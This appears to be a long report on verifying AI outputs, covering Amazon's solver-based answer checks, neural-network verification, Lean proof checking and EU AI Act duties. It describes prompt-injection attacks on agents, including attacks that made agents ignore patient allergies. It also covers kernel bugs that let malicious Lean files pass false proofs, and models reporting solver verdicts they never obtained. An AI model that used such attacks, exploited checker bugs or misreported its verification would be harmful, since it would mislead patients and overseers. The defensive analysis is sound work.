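| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid | Invalid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| Full-time, 3 months | Not eligible | Satisfiable | Valid |

When An and colleagues compared their system with language models acting as judges, they told the judges that an answer much like the one in the third row was invalid. The one-way rule doesn't imply that, though most people would read the policy that way.

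The service also has verdicts for premises that contradict the rules (Impossible), text for which the translators give different results, text they can't translate and text too complex to process.

Solvers are particularly good at finding combinations of rules that people and language models overlook. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can afford a park ticket in the low season. The ordinary senior discount brings the price to $35.75, and two Claude models agreed with the answer "No". The solver found that the senior can afford the ticket by buying $15 of park credit for $9, which reduces the discount but lowers the total to about $35.34.

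### What the evaluation measured

An and colleagues tested the system on questions from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which answers hold only under stated conditions. They started from 391 labelled questions about 59 documents and created wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set had 377 answers that were valid and 186 that were not. They ran each of the 563 cases three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the rules that the software extracted from the documents.

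The system approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − wrong approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 99.4%.

The checker confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this definition of soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because companies running chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. An employee who sees "Valid" would care more about the share of approvals that are wrong, which was 10 of 179, or about 1 in 18.

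To reduce translation errors, the service has three language models translate each answer separately, and the solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree before the service gives a verdict.

| Method | Soundness | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 98.4% | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
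| Two of three translations agree | 99.2% | 14 | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| All three translations agree | 99.4% | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 30 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier solver-based system | 99.9% | 1 | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. LINC made fewer wrong approvals but failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases. The unanimous judges used no formal logic, and their approvals were wrong only slightly more often than Amazon's. Much of Amazon's soundness advantage over the judges therefore comes from approving fewer answers.

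If the hospital showed employees only approved answers, its chatbot would decline 89% of questions like these. A third of the test answers were not valid, so a perfect checker would need to decline only about 29% to reach the same 5.6% error rate, according to the formula for the minimum abstention rate.

The share of wrong approvals also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The system approved 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of the others. If those rates held for other chatbots, about 0.6% of approvals would be wrong for one that is right 95% of the time, and about 11% for one that is right half the time. An and colleagues caution that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

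#### What human review added

Human review of the rules seems to help a lot. An and colleagues extracted rules from Ryanair's refund policy and spent several hours correcting them. On 62 test cases, the system then confirmed 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and wrongly approved none, down from two. But about two-thirds of the tests had been available during the corrections, and only 18 of the 62 involved invalid answers. Even if all the tests had been new, no errors in 18 cases would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system wrongly approves fewer than about 15% of invalid answers.

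The review also exposed problems in the policy itself. The policy said a refund was possible after a five-hour delay but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim one. It also said that people who missed a flight that operated get no refund, then listed exceptions much later. The software had turned that general statement into a rule without exceptions, so it marked a correct answer about a passenger who was denied boarding as Impossible.

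The solver can also return the rules that a rejected answer broke, or the missing condition that would settle it, so that a language model can revise the answer for another check. With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. However, each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. After up to ten rounds on the ConditionalQA cases, the system had approved an answer to one of the 14 questions that could not be answered from the documents.

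### "Up to 99%"

In its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". In *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS contrasted the service with methods that assign probabilities to outcomes. Neither document describes the test behind the 99% figure.

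The phrase is hard to reconcile with the published evaluation. Taken literally, it refers to the share of correct responses detected, which was 14.9%. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4% because the system rejected so many correct answers. Only soundness exceeded 99%. AWS may have obtained its figure on other data or with carefully reviewed rules, and "up to" allows for one favourable case. But a hospital that took the phrase to mean that the service would recognise 99 of every 100 correct answers could find that it recognises far fewer.

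### How a valid proof can approve a wrong answer

The solver's step is as reliable as mathematics usually is. AWS's documentation states that the translation step may contain errors because language models perform it, and that the verdict is right if the translation is. A wrong approval therefore requires a mistake in the rules, the translation or the solver:

P(wrong approval) ≤ P(faulty rules) + P(faulty translation) + P(solver error)

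The last term is close to zero. The first two can only be estimated by testing, as with the financial fact-checker VeriFin, because the original text has no formal meaning to compare with the formula.

In an example from AWS, the translators may record "2 years" as 2 months if the description of the months variable doesn't mention units. Suppose the hospital has adopted both rules and the chatbot wrongly tells a full-time nurse with two years of service that they are not eligible. The solver receives months = 2, correctly proves that someone with two months of service is not eligible, and returns Valid. Comparing the three models' translations won't reveal the error if they all make the same mistake with the units.

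The verdict also covers only what the variables can express. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service will probably list the phrase as untranslated, so the hospital's software should treat such entries as warnings. The solver assumes the employee's premises are true, so an employee who falsely claims to work full-time will get an answer that is valid only for full-time staff.

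### Different formulas with the same verdict

Testing a translated rule by its verdicts misses many errors. Suppose a handbook requires "at least 12 months" of service and the software translates this as "months > 12". The two versions give different verdicts only for an employee with exactly 12 months, so tests without such an employee won't expose the mistake.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, studied this kind of error in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). They collected 950 translations of 197 reasoning problems by language models and used a solver to compare each one with a reference formula. In 260 cases, the translation gave the same verdict as the reference but was not logically equivalent to it. They did not test Amazon's service, so this is not its error rate, but the result shows that such errors occur without anyone planting them.

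They then compared ways of detecting the faulty translations without the reference, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking only the verdict scored 0.5, because the verdicts were identical. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863, which supports Amazon's decision to compare several. A language model trained to recognise faulty translations scored 0.961. However, it learned to match the reference formulas, which are themselves one reading of the text. On a set of disputed cases, it was worse than an ordinary language-model judge at predicting how a panel of other models interpreted the text.

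Other studies found errors in different subjects. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of machine translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning, for instance by dropping a condition from a theorem. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts added assumptions that were not in the source. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) found valid proofs based on unfaithful translations, and language-model judges caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes. The reference answers can also be wrong. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) discarded 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies.

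One response is to rely less on language models for checking. *FOL-Proof* (2026) parses the original sentence with a fixed grammar, derives a formula by rule, and tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent. If the formulas are equivalent, the software issues a certificate that anyone can recheck. The software abstains if the grammar can't handle the sentence.

### Translating there and back

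Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, look for translation errors without a reference formula:

1. A language model translates a rule into logic.
2. A separate call to the model, which doesn't see the original rule, translates the formula back into English.
3. Another call translates this new English sentence into logic.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

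If the formulas differ, a language model uses all four texts to diagnose which translation went wrong first. The system uses that diagnosis to repair the faulty step, then redoes the later steps and checks again, up to three times.

They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent.

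| Rules and translating model | No repair | Start again from scratch | Repair the diagnosed step | Same, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT | 66.2% | 84.4% | 77.9% | 94.7% |

Targeted repair worked well with Claude, but with GPT it worked no better than starting again. GPT attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife ones. Results on both sets of rules were best when Claude made the diagnosis and GPT did the rest. Much of GPT's bias came from an instruction to check the steps in order. Without that instruction, GPT attributed the error to the first step far less often.

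The two formulas can agree and still misstate the original rule. If the first translation drops "unless the road is closed", the English version made from it will lack the exception too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with their English reconstructions. It flagged a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed the agreement check and 28% of those that failed. These rates are rough because that model also makes mistakes, but many possible errors clearly remain even when the formulas agree.

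A roundtrip check did less well on Singh and colleagues' own data, scoring 0.578, barely better than chance. They were looking only for errors that leave the verdict unchanged, which a roundtrip check may be especially likely to miss. A hospital could use the method to find rules that need attention, but should still review those that pass.

The rules that no method could repair had features such as exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depend on another quantity, and concepts missing from the vocabulary, all of which are common in benefit rules.

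### Turning the solver's result back into prose

Using a language model to explain the solver's result adds another translation. *Know Your Limits* describes models that reported a definite result, such as a contradiction, without running the solver. When the researchers ran it, the result was neutral. In the leave example, such a model would tell an employee that the handbook settles a question it leaves open.

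Models that receive the real verdict usually repeat it correctly. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open models verified verdicts to report. Under ordinary conditions, four made no errors and the fifth reversed 4 of 240. Misleading text alongside the verdict caused far more reversals, and warning the models about it reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. Huang and Deng recommend that a program print the conclusion directly from the verdict, so that no model can change it.

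Amazon's service avoids part of this problem because the chatbot writes its answer before the check, and the hospital can show the checked text unchanged. If a model then shortens the answer or adds a caveat, the new text needs its own check. The service reports its findings but never blocks an answer, so the hospital's own software has to wait for the check, which takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and hold back any answer that isn't found Valid.

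### Where written rules exist

AWS suggests using the service for mortgage approvals, zoning, insurance eligibility and employee benefits, where an organisation has already written down who qualifies for what, often with numerical limits. Tax has similar rules. As an alternative to translating legislation automatically, An and colleagues mention Catala, a programming language designed for turning statutes into executable code, with support for general rules and their exceptions. People write the code themselves, so no language model has to extract the rules, but a chatbot's answer would still need translating before a program could compare it with the code.

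The hospital's patient chatbot could use the service for some questions, such as whether a dose exceeds the formulary's maximum for a child's age and weight. The service couldn't check whether a discharge letter is clear or whether a worried parent should come in tonight, unless someone first reduced those judgements to rules. AWS advises customers to avoid vague language and subjective criteria in source documents, and describes automated reasoning as unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

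People may disagree about what a written rule means. In the interview *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice-president who worked on the service, names this as one of the field's biggest challenges, along with getting autoformalization right. Complex rules often contain contradictions that nobody notices until a group tries to agree on an interpretation. A solver can find a contradiction between two leave rules, but the hospital has to decide which one it meant.

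### What the hospital could show a regulator

The hospital can obtain this assurance without seeing the chatbot's weights or training records. It could give a regulator:

- the numbered version of the rules in force on a given day, with the handbook sentence behind each one and the name of whoever approved it;
- for each answer, the original text, its translation, any untranslated parts, the verdict and the rules that support it;
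- the results of tests on real questions, including the share of approvals that were wrong and the share of correct answers that the service turned down.

The regulator could rerun the solver on the logged formulas and confirm the verdict without trusting AWS. This is stronger evidence than a language-model judge's opinion, because an inspector who disagrees can point to the wrong rule or premise. To check the translation, someone still has to compare the employee's question with the formula. That might take a few minutes for a disputed answer, but nobody could do it for every answer.

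The hospital could truthfully say that the claim translated from a particular answer follows from the approved rules and the stated premises. To describe the service as a whole, it could report how often the approved answers in its test sample were wrong. It would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the rules or AWS changed the translation models.

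## Formal proof: from small aircraft networks to computer-checked mathematics

Amazon's solver proves that an answer follows from written rules. Engineers also prove that a small neural network behaves in a stated way for every input in some range, which requires the network's weights. Alternatively, they can have a model of any size write a proof or a program and then check it. This approach requires only the finished text, and in 2026 it helped settle some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

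### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, which was large for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

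In 2017 a team at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver for proving properties of such networks. Reluplex proved that one of the networks advises a strong right turn for every input in which another aircraft is 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and flying almost straight at the drone, with speeds within stated limits. The proof does not show that the turn will prevent a collision. For another property, Reluplex found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

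The difficulty for a solver comes from the network's hidden units. ACAS Xu uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two such units and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to work out an interval for each quantity in turn. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This interval is too loose to prove the property because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both be large at once.

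The solver can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem at *x* = 0:

- If *x* is at least 0, then *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1.
- If *x* is at most 0, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.8 instead, the solver could have returned *x* = 0.9 as a counterexample.

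Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a proof could in principle require checking 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by initially letting some units break the ReLU rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting into cases only when repeated repairs to a unit fail.

### Why this hasn't worked for chatbots

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe formal verifiers as slow and limited to ReLU networks smaller than real aerospace models. Some later tools handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that small changes to a given image won't alter its label.

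An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and even Open-1B has more than 100,000 times as many. Language models also multiply computed values together, so splitting each unit at zero no longer leaves a simple linear problem. Interval bounds usually get looser with each layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

Faster solvers wouldn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. The region around an ACAS Xu input is a range of distances, angles and speeds, but a question about ibuprofen has no such range. If a 20-word question has five acceptable choices for each word, it has about 95 trillion versions, even without changing the word order. And no one can write "the advice is medically sound" as an inequality between output scores. A solver might prove that the model always scores "4" highest as the next token after a certain sentence, but the hospital wants a guarantee about the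 whole answer.

### How aviation assures larger networks

Aviation engineers rely on evidence about training and testing for networks that are too large to verify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on this with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe their process, which they call W-shaped:

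1. Derive requirements for the learned component from those for the aircraft system.
2. Collect and label data that fits those requirements, with separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the measures of success, the candidate designs and the rule for selecting a model.
4. Train, compare models on the validation data and select one.
5. Evaluate the selected model on the test data, and study its failures.
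6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
7. Check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use.
8. Have the data and its use checked independently, then verify the requirements for the whole system.

The conversion needs its own checks because it can change the model's calculations. A proof about a network with exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the onboard version, which uses rounded arithmetic.

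NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) compiled a similar list of evidence for American regulators in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. The list includes evidence about the requirements, the data, the trained model and its integration into the aircraft. They mainly consider networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. They leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, a gap similar to the one Rushby found in the older software standards.

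Durand and colleagues worked through an example for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. A camera system helps guide the aircraft during landing, and a neural network finds the runway in each image. Other software tracks the runway's corners, calculates the aircraft's position and rejects implausible results. The design allows the network to fail to find the runway on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches.

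By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with real flights would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, but the test set had 3,488 images from nine flights. The team therefore used a simulator and an algorithm that chooses which combination of distance and glide angle to test next. The algorithm fits a simple model of where the detector fails and weights each failure by how often those conditions occur.

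The team deliberately stopped the example after 33 iterations, with an estimated failure rate of 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. These estimates depend on the simulator and the fitted model, and could miss a failure caused by something the simulator doesn't vary, such as an unusual runway marking.

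Durand and colleagues put less weight on training records than EASA does. They argue that a certifier needs full traceability for the finished model and the test data, and that records of the training data are good practice but may matter less. That seems reasonable for a runway detector if the tests cover the conditions it will be used in, but less convincing for a model that might contain a backdoor.

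### How a proof checker works

A proof checker can verify a proof without any information about the system that wrote it. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof.

Lean treats a proof that "if A, then B" as a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose a file contains a proof *f* that the square of any even number is even, and a proof *p* that 6 is even. Applying *f* to 6 and *p* gives a proof that 36 is even. The kernel checks that *p* proves exactly what *f* requires. If someone supplied a proof that 6 is positive instead, the kernel would reject the step. A long proof consists of millions of such steps, built on definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms.

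Writing these proofs used to take people years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had taken 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Proof writers can also cite results from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

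### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, in which speeds grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for the answer and published four statements, labelled A to D. Proving any one of them would settle the problem.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of statements C and D of the problem, which say that the equations can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the argument 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

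In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove that a singularity can form even with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They calculated an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. This proof also has a Lean version.

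An auditor would have found it very hard to certify how OpenAI's model was trained. The company had not released the model and was still training it, and the agents switched to a newer version during the work. None of this affects whether the Lean proof is valid. Anyone with the file can run a checker on it, as they could if a person had written it.

The Lean proof gives less assurance about the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the written proof, and that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve in general. If Hansen is right about the mismatch, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem stated in Lean, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that a computer has checked it.

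### Does the theorem say what people think it says?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

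No valid proof of that statement can exist, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the translator accidentally required *n* to be both even and odd, no number would qualify, and the kernel would correctly accept a very short proof.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows how easily readers can misunderstand "checked in Lean". The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an open question since 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw the Lean file next to the paper could easily have assumed it did.

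Some theorem statements are long enough to need their own audit. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

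The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was easier in this respect. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on four grounds:

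1. The statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The whole library compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The library proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

For the third point, the community used two tools, including Comparator. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Comparator starts from a challenge file that contains the statement with the proof left blank. A submission fills in the blank, and Comparator checks it against the challenge. A regulator could write the challenge file and use the same arrangement for software.

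Anyone with a powerful computer could repeat these checks without Anthropic's permission. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker nanoda accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks and began a readable guide, which had reached 265 pages after two days. The guide still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't fully prove.

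### Can the checker be wrong?

On 25 July 2026, someone published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Three days later, a researcher traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. The bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026). Nanoda had a different bug, and a single file could exploit both.

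Two independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents but less well against an attacker who studies both. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects such exploits to continue because AI is good at finding these bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, agrees that AI is good at finding them but has not yet seen an AI agent exploit one unless someone asked it to. Whether agents do this unasked affects how to interpret earlier proofs, but a regulator accepting proofs from strangers should plan for the attack either way.

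Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying checkmarks beside a short, nonsensical proof because of a flaw in how Lean splits strings. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so a successful compile alone would have been weak evidence. The other checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which contained no executable code.

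Breitner responded by writing a checker, con-leche, and proving it correct. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a false theorem if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Its users still have to trust the computer and the software that runs it, but they no longer have to trust that its programmer made no mistakes.

### Verified software

Con-leche is verified code, a program with a proof that it meets its specification. AI could make such programs much cheaper, because a model can write both the program and the proof. A buyer would then need to examine the specification and run the proof checker, but wouldn't need to read the program or know which model wrote it.

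A formal proof guarantees only what the specification includes. An obvious specification for file-compression software is that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. A program can satisfy this and still crash on a damaged file that no compressor would produce.

Something similar happened with lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib rewritten in Lean, with proofs that its code is correct for every possible input. A later search found no bugs in the proved code but found two outside it, so a user could still have been attacked. One bug, which the specification didn't cover, allowed an attacker to stop the program from working. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that Lean programs need to run.

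### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

An AI agent's actions are often easier to specify than its words. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, such as cancelling an order, and the gate allows it only if a policy written in Lean permits it.

Suppose the hospital gives an agent tools for managing appointments. Its policy could contain three kinds of rule:

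- Permit: a patient may cancel their own appointments.
- Requirement: the patient must have confirmed this particular cancellation.
- Forbid: nobody may cancel an operation through the agent.

The gate allows an action if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no check fails because of missing data. A message saying "the patient has already agreed" has no effect, because the gate checks the hospital's own records for confirmation. Sankar and colleagues proved once, before deployment, that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy, so individual actions don't need new proofs.

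They tested the gate on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies, using five Qwen models with up to 27 billion weights. The policies had 45 rules. In 1,390 runs without the gate, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions. With the gate they carried out none, as expected from the proof. Task completion fell only slightly, from 72.7% without the gate to 70.9% with it when refusals came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

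The policies covered only the rules that a tool could enforce. A language-model judge using the full written rules still flagged 6.5% of the gated runs, compared with 9.7% of the ungated ones. Some of those flags were the judge's errors, and others concerned rules that nobody had formalised.

A second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. When the instructions came directly in the request, the gate reduced successful attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy in this test let agents read records but not change them. For telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, legitimate success stayed at about 75%. A gate can prevent attacks by blocking nearly everything, just as a filter can be safe by returning empty answers, so a deployer should report both the attack success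 rate and the legitimate task success rate.

The gate can't stop harm in the text of a reply. In customer service and travel, attacks of this kind succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it. Several types of medical attack, including ones that made the agent ignore a patient's allergies, still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time with the gate.

The hospital could install such a gate without seeing the model's weights. It could then truthfully say that the agent can't take an action its policy forbids, provided every action passes through the gate and the records are accurate. The confirmation records need particular care because the proof doesn't cover how consent is recorded. In the tests, another model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

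### When is checking cheaper than generating?

These methods work best when a solution is hard to find and easy to check. Finding the factors of 15,347 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone can check the answer, 103 × 149, with one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) make this argument with Sudoku in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*. A neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer starting digits. A stronger network reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles by generating 4,096 candidate solutions for each and choosing among them. Neither figure shows whether a particular solution is right, but a simple program can determine this by checking the rows, columns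 and boxes. Kong and colleagues recommend such checks when the rules are strict and can be written down, checking takes much less computation than solving, and mistakes have serious consequences.

Checking a proof can take a lot of computing resources. The Xena Project's author ran out of memory when compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. But the check only has to be done once, and many people can then rely on the result.

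Some of the hospital's work fits the conditions. A program can check that a staff rota gives everyone enough rest and leaves no shift empty, even if the rota took hours to produce. But to check whether a discharge summary leaves out anything important, a doctor has to read the patient's record and decide what matters, which is most of the work of writing the summary. A program could check that every drug in the summary appears in the record, but it couldn't check that the summary mentions the one drug the next doctor needs to know about unless someone had written a rule for choosing it.

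Experts may disagree about what advice to give. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that competent experts can differ over whether a piece of work meets a requirement, so no formula can settle the matter. Tan divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work and chose a method of assurance for each. An AI-written program for drawing the part passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but the evidence that they were precise enough fell short of the standard set in advance, so the software didn't pass them and an engineer had to decide.

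## The EU AI Act: what the law asks a provider to prove

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that supply AI in the European Union to produce certain kinds of evidence. It sets one group of duties for *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and another for *general-purpose AI models*, the large models on which other companies build products. Most of these duties concern how a company built and tested its system, and a few concern the system's average performance, but none requires a provider to show that a particular answer is correct.

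### The duties for high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. If the hospital's chatbot were meant to guide treatment, it would probably count as a medical device and could be high-risk for that reason.

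The provider's main duties are:

| Duty | What the provider has to show | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | It looked for foreseeable risks, reduced them and tested the system against thresholds set in advance | Process and average performance |
| Data governance (Article 10) | It examined its training and test data for gaps and bias | Process |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | It keeps an up-to-date file on the system's design, training and tests | Process and average performance |
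| Logging (Article 12) | The system automatically records events during use | A record of individual cases |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can disregard or override an output | A safeguard for individual cases |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system reaches an appropriate level, which the instructions declare | Average performance |
| Quality management (Article 17) | It has written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Process |
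| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | It collects and analyses evidence on performance in use | Process and average performance |

Most of the evidence goes into the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must include the design choices, the training methods, the origin of the data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The documentation describes the training, but the Act does not require replayable files like Open-1B's or a cryptographic proof that the description is true.

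According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life, but the article contains no numbers. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, while the provider chooses the measure and declares the result. Article 9 mentions "probabilistic thresholds", so a provider could use a certified error rate like those Kotte calculated, but it could also report a simple average from one test set.

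Logs cover individual cases, but they only record what happened. If a tool misreads a payslip, the log may help an investigator find the mistake months later. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Two rules outside the high-risk chapter apply more directly to outputs. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. The mark doesn't indicate whether the content is true, so an output that gives a wrong dose would still comply with the article if it were properly marked.

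The other rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider that doesn't intend its system to produce such material, but could foresee that it might, must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such outputs or make them sufficiently unlikely, so even for outputs this harmful, the provider doesn't have to prove that its system can never produce one.

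### Self-assessment or a notified body

Before launching a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out two procedures for the assessment.

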